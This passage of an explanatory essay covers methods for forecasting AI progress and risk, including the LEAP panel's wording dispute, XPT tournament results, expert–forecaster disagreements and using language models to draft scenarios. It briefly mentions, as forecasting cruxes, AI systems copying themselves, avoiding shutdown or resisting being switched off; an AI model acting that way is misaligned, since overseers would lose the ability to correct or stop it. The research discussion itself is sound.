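2. **Decomposition.** Planners write scenarios in the usual way, then break them down into drivers, narrower subdrivers and observable signals. They turn the signals into questions with resolution criteria and keep those with high value of information.
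3. **Mapping.** They arrange the questions by signal and driver, so that everyone can see which part of a scenario each one bears on.
4. **Reintegration.** As forecasts change, the team feeds the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons back into the scenarios. If a question resolves in a way that contradicts a key assumption, the team re-examines the assumption.
5. **Resolution and repetition.** The team briefs policymakers on the revised scenarios, ideally in time for their planning cycle, and starts again.

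For the safety office, "how well companies protect their models" might be a driver, a public accusation of theft a signal, and event A the question. The office would ask for forecasts every few months. If the probability of event A rose from 10% to 30% and nothing else changed, the estimate for event B would rise from 15% to about 20%. The planners would then have a reason to revisit the stories that involve theft.

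The fourth step is the hardest, and most plans for combining the methods leave it vague. Someone has to decide how much a scenario's probability should change when event A becomes more likely, even though the scenario also depends on a dozen other things. That person will often be the scenario's author, who is attached to it. The team could limit this problem by writing down in step 2, before anybody knows the answers, how much each answer should change the probability of each scenario.

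### What the questions leave out

The five questions about the stolen weights could all resolve yes without the story coming true. Congress could pass the law in March because of an accident, and the theft could follow in November. The questions leave out the order of events and their causes, which a planner needs most.

Some ideas change a lot when they are turned into questions that can be forecast. One of FRI's experts thought an important warning sign would be the arrival of advanced AI that plans and understands its strategic position, as Carlsmith had defined it. There is no direct way to measure that, so the question became whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident such a system existed. This question is easy to settle, but forecasters have to predict one man's opinion as well as the technology. Another question used prizes at machine-learning conferences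 as part of a test of whether safety research had made progress.

A list of questions covers slow changes and distant outcomes worst, because it favours events that happen on a specific date and that someone announces. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* acknowledges that gains from better forecasting may be modest and limited to a planning horizon of one to five years, but argues that even those would be worth having. A team that plans for 2050 should therefore keep the full scenarios next to the questions and note which parts of each scenario no question covers.

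No published study appears to show that the full cycle, from scenario to questions to a revised plan, leads to better decisions, and nobody has yet compared the decisions of an office that runs the cycle with those of one that doesn't. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* describes its approach as exploratory. FRI measured how much forecasters expected the answers to change their minds, but it won't learn whether they do until the first questions resolve around 2030. The nearest evidence from government is discouraging. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites research on the American intelligence community's forecasting tournament and a similar effort, which found that policymakers had essentially ignored the forecasts. Forecasters had worked on those tournaments for years with little input from the officials meant to use the results. Better-chosen questions might have found more readers,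 but even relevant questions can't improve decisions if officials don't look at the answers.

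## Asking panels for the probability of a whole AI scenario

Some researchers keep scenarios whole rather than breaking them into dated questions. They describe a few possible futures, typically with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and ask a panel to divide 100% among them. Different people then write the scenarios and estimate their probabilities, but the two jobs still share information because panelists read the full descriptions. The answers also depend on how many futures are listed, as the doctors' diagnoses did.

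### Three descriptions of 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. The institute's paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes LEAP as a monthly survey of what experts and the public believe about AI, and why. The first surveys included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also responded.

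One question in the first survey described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. The descriptions covered what AI could do, whether or not anyone used it. A skill counted only if AI could perform it about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

- **Slow progress.** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student but rarely solves hard problems in new ways. It handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. In some homes a robot loads the dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help.
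- **Moderate progress.** AI does almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days and drafts novels that publishers would accept after normal editing. Driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid progress.** AI compresses years of research into months or days and beats every freelance software engineer. It writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and negotiates the contracts, and household robots fix the plumbing.

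On average, experts gave 28% to slow and 23% to rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute first reported these figures as the chance of each scenario. Within days of publication, Yarrow Bouchard objected in an online forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (Bouchard 2025).

### Best match, missing option, high floor

Panelists in the survey had to say which scenario would *best match* the world in 2030, but the report omitted those words. A scenario can be the best match without coming true. If AI outperformed every programmer in 2030 but no robot could load a dishwasher, none of the three descriptions would fit, and panelists would still have to choose one. Connacher Murphy, an author of the report, accepted this point in a reply to Bouchard and promised to restore the qualification.

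The list also had no option for outcomes that fit none of the scenarios. If AI had stopped improving in 2025, "slow" would have been the nearest description, so the 28% covers both the slow scenario and any slower progress. Bouchard would have made the lowest scenario one in which AI hardly improves. Murphy replied that every extra scenario makes the survey longer, and that tired respondents give worse answers. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, conceded that the list could have included an option for progress slower than all three. This option would have added one line to a question of three and a half pages.

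The remaining complaint about the list was that the slow scenario assumed too much progress. Panelists who take it as the minimum may raise all their expectations. Bouchard pointed out that even Metaculus users, who tend to expect fast progress, expected a reliable general household robot in mid-2032. Murphy answered that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Tereick argued that if the panel had considered the slow scenario a high bar, its answers would have reflected this. Bouchard replied that if the slow scenario had received 95%, people could equally have said that the panel had seen through the framing. Measuring the effect of the wording would require giving a second version of the question to other panelists.

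Bouchard was right about the method. Wording can have enormous effects, and not only on estimates of when labour will be automated. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as lightning strikes. Murphy thought this problem was specific to very small probabilities, and nobody thinks rapid progress is a one-in-a-million event. But smaller effects of wording could easily have gone unnoticed.

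The slow scenario's software requirements have turned out to be modest, though its requirements for household robots are harder to meet. In software, it requires AI to succeed at only half of eight-hour jobs by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the evaluator METR had found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could do tasks that take a human expert about three hours with 80% success.

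### A vote share is not a probability

A more basic problem emerged a week later. The survey had asked for a forecast of a vote, namely what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Bouchard compared it with an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the votes does not mean she has a 55% chance of winning. The forum writer titotal then explained the difference and distinguished three questions that the report had conflated.

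The answers can differ widely. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 70% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she still expects 15% to choose it, because people disagree about what counts as rapid. She also thinks "rapid" is 95% likely to be the most common choice if progress is rapid, and 2% likely if it isn't.

| Question | Calculation | Her answer |
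|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | her starting belief | 10% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 2% | 11.3% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 15% | 20.5% |

LEAP asked the third question and scores the answers by squared error. Her best answer under that rule is the average share she expects, 20.5%, which gives an expected penalty of about 0.027. Answering 10%, her actual probability of rapid progress, would raise the expected penalty to 0.038. The rule therefore gives her a reason not to report that probability, which is the number most readers want.

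Readers can't easily work backwards from the share to the probability. If s is the share she states, a the share she expects to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid, and b the share she expects to choose it otherwise, her probability of rapid progress is

p = (s − b) / (a − b)

With the values of 70% and 15% used above, an answer of 23% implies a probability of 14.5%. If an expert trusts the panel less and expects 60% and 20%, the same answer implies a probability of 7.5%. If she expects the panel to be reluctant to call anything rapid, and so uses 50% and 5%, it implies 40%. The share equals the probability when she expects everyone to judge correctly, so that a is 100% and b is zero. That expectation would be reasonable for a question about whether a volcano had erupted, but not for one about whether AI could write a prizewinning novel.

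Probably few panelists did this algebra in the middle of a long survey. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said in the discussion of Bouchard's post that he had misread the question as asking for the chance that each scenario would win the vote. The institute's report had made the same mistake in a footnote, while its main text gave the figures as plain probabilities. titotal concludes that many respondents probably mixed up the questions too. If so, the 23% averages answers to different questions, and correcting the report cannot separate them.

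### Why the institute asked about a panel

By early December 2025 the institute had changed the report and its announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But it defended the design of the question. People in 2030 may not agree on which scenario came true, so nobody could score a direct probability of rapid progress. The institute wants to find out whose forecasts are accurate, and a vote gives it a definite result to score them against. FRI had a similar problem in its conditional trees with advanced AI that plans strategically, and solved it by asking what Carlsmith would say.

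Ezra Karger of the institute gave titotal another reason to ask panelists what their colleagues will say. A stubborn panelist might call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking him to predict his colleagues' answers separates his own view from the panel's, and a researcher can reward him for being right. titotal answers that a single number can't separate the two. A panelist who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may think rapid progress has an even chance and trust the panel to recognise it, or may think the panel will answer at random.

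titotal would therefore ask for the direct probability first, even though nobody can score it. Scoreable questions would follow, about which scenario the panel will choose most often and how many panelists will agree with the respondent if a given scenario happens. In the example above, the expert would answer 10%, 11.3% and 70%, and readers would know both what she thinks of AI and what she thinks of the panel. The cost is a longer survey, which Murphy had wanted to avoid.

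Karger also complained that the critics were concentrating on one question, when several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. titotal agrees that the error doesn't invalidate the rest of the report, since this was one of 18 questions. But this question came closest to asking whether AI would soon transform the world, and people quote the results of such questions without the rest of the report. Bouchard wrote the original post after someone used the 23% figure to argue that she should raise her estimate of the probability of artificial general intelligence by 2030.

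### Economists assume the rapid scenario

A panel can also take a scenario as given and forecast its effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same three descriptions. They asked people how likely each scenario was and, separately, what would happen to the American economy in it. They also asked for unconditional forecasts, which take every possibility into account. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

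On average, the economists gave a 38.6% probability to slow AI progress, 47.4% to moderate progress and 14.0% to rapid progress. They also made economic forecasts. Labour force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Outcome | Unconditional forecast | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
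| Labour force participation, start of 2030 | 61.0% | 59.3% |
| Labour force participation, start of 2050 | 58.3% | 55.0% |

If progress is slow, the economists expect participation of 59.2% in 2050, so the difference between slow and rapid AI is 4.2 percentage points. Karger and colleagues convert this into roughly 10 million lost jobs. They warn that the difference doesn't isolate AI's effect, because a world with rapid AI would probably differ from one with slow AI in other ways too.

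The economists' unconditional forecast of 2.5% growth is barely above the recent rate of 2.4%, even though they gave moderate and rapid AI progress a combined probability of 61.4%. The scenario probabilities therefore show that they doubt what capable AI would do to the economy, rather than whether AI will improve much. In their written reasons, they most often cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, and they also mentioned ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips.

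The economists' median forecasts for growth in 2025–2029 were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate and 3.3% with rapid. Weighting these by the scenario probabilities gives 2.47%, close to the 2.5% they forecast directly, though medians don't have to combine this neatly. Doubling the probability of rapid progress to 28%, and reducing the other two in proportion, raises the result only to 2.60%, so choosing 14% or 23% for rapid progress hardly changes this forecast. A planner would learn more from finding out whether rapid AI progress would raise growth to 3.3% or to 10%.

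Experts disagree much more about what would happen within a scenario than about how likely each scenario is. In forecasts of economic growth to 2030, the first kind of disagreement accounts for 15.5% of the total variance and the second for only 0.4%. Most of the rest is each expert's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts' disagreement about the economy is mostly about the effects of capable AI rather than how soon it will arrive.

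The dates weaken that conclusion. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth period ends at the beginning of that year, so much of the progress in the rapid scenario could come too late to affect growth in that period. The forecasts for 2050 depend on 20 more years of progress that the scenarios don't specify. Two economists who assume slow progress to 2030 may still disagree about AI in 2040, and the analysis would count that as disagreement about economic effects. Also, only 147 of the 4,866 experts whom the researchers contacted completed the survey.

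The economists' 14% also isn't a plain probability of rapid progress, because their survey asked how likely each scenario was to be the most common choice of a future expert panel, the second of the three questions in the example. It also reminded respondents to allow for uncertainty about AI and disagreement among the experts. The expert in the example would have answered 20.5% in LEAP and 11.3% in this survey while holding the same beliefs. Some of the gap between LEAP's 23% and the economists' 14% may therefore come from the wording rather than from greater scepticism among economists. The survey also gave respondents LEAP's early averages before they answered, so the two results aren't independent.

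### LEAP in 2026

In February 2026, LEAP gave its own panel a shortened version of the economic survey. The median economist in LEAP gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, compared with 10% for the median economist in the other sample. The researchers suggest that the difference may come from who took part and when they answered. The two groups' growth forecasts for each scenario were much closer.

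The April and May 2026 survey repeated another question from the first wave, which asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank among past technologies. Panelists divide 100% among levels of impact, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The scale also has lower levels for minor inventions, so sceptics can assign their probability there. On average, experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Asking the same people again is useful even when the question is imperfectly worded, because misreading it the same way both times distorts the change in their answers less than the answers themselves.

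Later surveys have used the scenarios mainly as assumptions. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert expects losses from cybercrime by 2031 to be about 52% higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, based on a survey from June and July 2026, reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 is 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Forecasters expect life satisfaction to stay almost flat in both scenarios.

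The Forecasting Research Institute has changed its wording in some places. Its spring survey asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute reports a median of 80% among experts and, assuming it happens, a median date of 2050. Because the question sets a threshold, the answer is a probability rather than a vote share, but it still depends on what the panel will say. Someone who is certain that AI will reach the required level by 2100, but unsure that the panel will agree, could still answer 80%. The economic survey's question has the same advantage, but the criticism can't have prompted that change, because the survey began a month before Bouchard's post. Neither question is the direct one that titotal proposed.

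## What panels of experts and forecasters have shown about AI

Assigning scenario generation and probability estimation to different people leaves open who should do which. A common answer is that domain experts should explain how things might happen, because they know the subject, and superforecasters should estimate the probabilities, because they have a record of accuracy. Superforecasters earned that record mostly on questions about politics and economics, and their accuracy may not carry over to AI. Since 2022, several hybrid panels, in which experts and skilled forecasters answer the same questions, have provided some evidence on whether it does.

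### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. Participants estimated the chance of global disasters by 2100 and answered dozens of shorter-range questions.

The tournament had four stages. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated the questions and forecast again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and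 written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. For extinction through nuclear war, the experts gave 0.55% and the superforecasters 0.074%, a gap of less than half a percentage point but a ratio of more than seven.

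People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Knowledge of AI can't explain that pattern, so some of the disagreement probably comes from differing general views of how fragile civilisation is.

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. But there may have been less debate than the design suggests. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. One participant, whose teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames", recalled spending 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waiting more than a week for a response, by which time the reasoning behind the forecast was no longer fresh in memory.

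The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Specialists who volunteer to spend months debating extinction may also think differently from those who decline.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the results AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks.

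| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The four results aren't independent tests, because anyone who misjudged the pace of language model progress would do badly on all four.

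The experts' advantage in forecasting AI may not come entirely from knowing about AI. They also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and there their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50, and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million, and experts 0.60 million. A general tendency to expect rapid change would produce both the better forecasts about AI and the worse ones about climate technology.

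Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most accurate group and the least accurate differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. But equal averages can hide a large gap on AI. In a hypothetical case, if superforecasters' Brier scores were 0.02 better than experts' on each of 34 questions and 0.17 worse on each of the four about AI, the two groups' averages would be the same. A planner who wants forecasts about AI should therefore look at the AI questions separately, though four are too few to settle much.

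Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did no better than two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend.

The rules did well partly because of the questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who gives such an event a 5% chance scores slightly worse each time than a rule that gives it zero, though the rule would have scored much worse if the event had happened. Others were about quantities that change slowly, where last year's direction is a good guide to this year's. To beat a rule that extends the trend, a forecaster has to know when the trend will break. People can always think of reasons why it might, such as a new subsidy for hydrogen, and are tempted to predict a change even though the trend usually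 continues.

When a trend is already steep, extrapolating it means predicting continued rapid change, so these results don't imply that AI forecasters should assume the future will look like the present.

The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. It did not beat trend extrapolation. It did somewhat better than the no-change rule, but the evidence for that is weak.

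### Why the scores did not settle the argument

The organisers had hoped to use people's accuracy about 2024 to decide whose views about 2100 to trust. This did not work, because the correlations between near-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero.

One reason is that the participants most and least concerned about AI often expected the same near future. The tournament report found surprisingly high agreement between them on 45 shorter-run indicators. When two people give an event nearly the same probability, its outcome is only weak evidence of which of them understands the world better. If one says 25% and the other says 20%, and the event happens, that favours the first person's view by odds of only 5 to 4.

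The questions also tested the wrong knowledge for estimating the risk of extinction. Someone can forecast the price of hydrogen well without knowing whether an advanced AI system would resist being switched off. Even the benchmark questions were only about what AI can do, while the risk of extinction also depends on what goals AI systems will have, how people will respond and how hard it is to kill everyone.

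More of the questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would count against the superforecasters, but it would leave most of the disagreement about extinction unresolved.

### Eight weeks of disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project to test whether more discussion would bring the two sides together. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others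 in the effective altruism community. Because the organisers chose people for their opinions, the project can't show what experts in general believe.

Participants spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and talking online and by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

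Even that small movement was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, and different expectations for the next few years explain little of it. The participants searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and concentrated on those that would resolve by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Economic growth and most measures of AI capability were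 weak cruxes, though people often argue about them.

Over longer periods, the two sides' forecasts were close. The median sceptic gave AI a 90% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. For a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population, the median was 30% among sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

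They still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived.

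This is a problem for the plan of taking mechanisms from experts and numbers from forecasters. The sceptics' 0.12% rested on their own claims about how the world works, such as that an advanced AI would find it hard to kill everyone, so it was not a neutral reading of the concerned group's mechanisms. A planner who attaches that number to a scenario written by the concerned group replaces some of the scenario's assumptions without saying which ones.

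### Asking what a test result would mean

Conditional questions can show more precisely where two groups disagree. In a pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI systems did well on various tests of research ability.

The first outcome was a threefold acceleration in AI progress. METR defined progress by effective compute, which combines the computing power behind a model with improvements in method. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one and its methods need half as much computing power for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. A threefold acceleration would mean that some two-year period before 2029 saw as much growth as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

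The experts' median for this was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups then assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%, which closed most of the gap.

High scores on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench had much less effect, because many participants already expected AI to reach them by 2027. A safety office choosing what to measure would spend more to run a month-long test, but the sceptics would learn something from the result that they don't already expect.

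The second set of questions concerned the effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of Covid. The experts' median was above 18% for every outcome, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap, because it raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions. Tripling estimates of 20% and 0.3%, for example, gives 60% and 0.9%, which are further apart in percentage points.

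Part of this disagreement may come from how people interpreted the question. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, but the superforecasters were split on that, so not everyone was imagining the same world. Superforecasters who accepted the implication could still doubt that energy use would change so quickly, given the physical work involved. The superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's premises followed the same pattern.

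The pilot included only eight experts. All eight had experience forecasting AI trends, but only one had a doctorate in computer science. The pilot therefore compared generalist forecasters with people who forecast AI, and its results are weak evidence of what most AI researchers would answer.

### Private estimates before discussion

A panel's results may also depend on when its members see one another's numbers. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed during the Cold War, experts answer a facilitator's question separately and anonymously. The facilitator then sends them a summary of the answers and asks them to reconsider. The rounds continue until the group converges or its disagreements stop changing. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior person to dominate, as can happen in ordinary meetings. *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* (Green, Armstrong and Graefe, 2007) calls such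 meetings an inefficient and ineffective way to forecast.

RAND researchers disagreed about the Delphi method. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, wrote that six experiments had shown promise for military, educational and business planning. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, argued that nobody should use it until experiments had established its principles. The lasting difficulty is that panellists may move towards the middle of the group's answers simply because they can see where it is. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises that a Delphi study supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger".

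Later protocols put less weight on agreement. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) credits Anca Hanea and colleagues with a structured protocol for combining judgments called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each panelist studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers and leads a discussion, which is meant to expose different readings of the question and share evidence. Panelists then privately estimate again, and the facilitator averages the second set without requiring them to agree.

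Suppose five people estimate the probability of event A, an official accusation that a foreign state has stolen an American model's weights. Their first answers are 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 45%, which average 14.6%. In the discussion, the fifth person learns that anonymous briefings to newspapers don't count, and drops to 12%. She also mentions a criminal investigation that the others hadn't heard about, and they move to 7%, 9%, 10% and 12%. The new average is 10%. The discussion has corrected a misreading and spread a fact, and the group still has a range of estimates to average.

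The private first answer matters because people find it hard to ignore someone else's number once they have seen it, as in the experiments with historical dates. The XPT also collected private answers first, though the benefit measurable in its accuracy review came from combining the forecasts.

### Chinese lithography machines

RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compared a Delphi workshop with crowd forecasting on China's progress in lithography, which matters for AI. Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon wafers, and American export controls restrict China's access to the best ones. Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND, told the RAND Forecasting Initiative in 2024 that her team wanted to know whether China could make its own, and planned to compare the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts.

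In *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), the crowd gave a 37% chance of this happening before 2026. To count, a machine using this older, deep ultraviolet technology had to process at least 140 wafers an hour, and prototypes were excluded. In *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), the crowd gave a 45% chance for the much harder extreme ultraviolet technology, with a deadline of 2030 and a lower threshold of 90 wafers an hour.

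RAND published its comparison of the workshop and the crowd in May 2026. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), the two identified similar factors, but the workshop was slightly more accurate and put more emphasis on how little time China had. The first deadline probably passed without a qualifying machine. In July 2026, RANE (2026) relayed a report that Chinese manufacturers had begun producing immersion deep ultraviolet machines and planned to ship about five that year.

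That is very little evidence for preferring workshops. If the right probability had been 37%, the answer would have been no 63% of the time, and after a no, the group that gave the lower probability scores better. The second question won't resolve until 2030. A fair comparison of the two methods would need dozens of questions, including some where the surprising outcome happened.

A third method starts from history. In June 2026, the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* used the record of ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market. The project judged that a Chinese deep ultraviolet prototype from 2025 resembled ASML's machines of 2007. ASML's technology took another 8 to 11 years before it could make advanced 7-nanometre chips, which suggests that China will reach that point between 2033 and 2036. The same reasoning puts Chinese extreme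 ultraviolet production at 2037 to 2039.

These dates make the crowd's 45% look high, but they don't directly contradict it because they are for large-scale commercial chipmaking, a stricter test than wafers per hour. ASML's history is also a weak base rate because it covers only one company. China can copy choices that took ASML years to reach, such as using tin droplets instead of xenon to generate the light, and it has recruited former ASML employees.

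It is also a base rate that a generalist would struggle to build, even though taking the outside view is supposed to be the forecaster's strength. Building it required knowing which old Dutch machine a new Chinese one resembles, and a three-year error in that match moves the forecast by three years.

### Which skills carry over to AI

Some forecasting skills seem to apply to almost any subject and don't require knowing how a language model works. People who use probabilities consistently and assign low probabilities to rare events did much better in the XPT than the educated public, and pooling their forecasts helped further.

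Forecasters' sense of how fast things normally change is harder to transfer to AI. On most political questions the status quo holds, so a forecaster who learns to expect little change will score well. The same habit leads forecasters to underestimate change when a technology improves quickly. Sarma and colleagues describe a series of benchmark forecasts that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins, while Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still expected too little progress.

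Together with the XPT's four benchmarks, this is a good reason to give people who know AI more weight on what AI systems will soon be able to do, but not to defer to them on the effects of those capabilities. The METR pilot found the widest disagreement on social effects, where no outcomes have yet shown who is right. The experts' forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture also show how much specialists can overestimate the spread of a technology that already works in principle.

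For near-term capabilities, a planning team could start from the current trend, collect private estimates from both groups, and ask anyone whose estimate departs from the trend to explain why in writing. For social effects, it should keep the two groups' figures apart, because hardly anyone in either group holds a view close to the average of 0.5% and 18%. Sarma and colleagues also want frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which would let planners choose forecasters by their record on AI rather than on other subjects.

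## Giving either job to a language model

The XPT took 169 people and about five months. A language model, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, can draft a scenario or estimate a probability in minutes, and a planning team can repeat the request hundreds of times. The team can then separate the two jobs without needing two groups of people. Humans could write the scenarios while a model estimates the probabilities, or the reverse, or separate copies of one model could do one job each.

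### Drafting scenarios and questions

To generate scenarios, the AI safety office might give a model its focal question and list of driving forces, and ask for thirty short stories instead of the workshop's four. It would then ask for the drivers behind each story, signals that those drivers are changing, and a yes/no question for each signal, much as in Integrated Strategic Forecasting. Staff would still choose which questions to keep.

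Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) automated the question writing in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 1,000 questions that resolve in or before 2028, working from example questions and topic tags, and another call to the model rejected any with unclear resolution criteria. The team also generated questions from news articles. Most of those would have resolved yes because they described events that had just happened, so a model wrote variants with different names. Combining questions can produce absurd conditionals, such as SpaceX's value in 2030 given a large rise in Sri Lanka's rice harvest, so a model also scored each combination for relevance. These filters improve individual questions, but they can't detect that a whole subject is missing.

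Another weakness of stories set in the future is that the model may write them from the standpoint of its own day. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 seemed to do this even when told to produce an authentic future text, perhaps because it treated any text about the future as fiction. The evidence was anecdotal and the model is old, but a planner who asks for a government report from 2031 may still get an imitation of what people were writing about 2031 when the model's training data ended.

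Thirty stories may also share one plot and differ only in the names. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) tried to guarantee variety by using automated planning software instead of a language model, partly because language models' narratives often contradict themselves. An analyst lists the actors, their aims, the events that could happen and the conditions each event needs. The software then searches every permitted sequence up to a set length and returns one scenario for each distinct ending. It doesn't rank endings by likelihood, so it doesn't favour familiar futures over strange ones.

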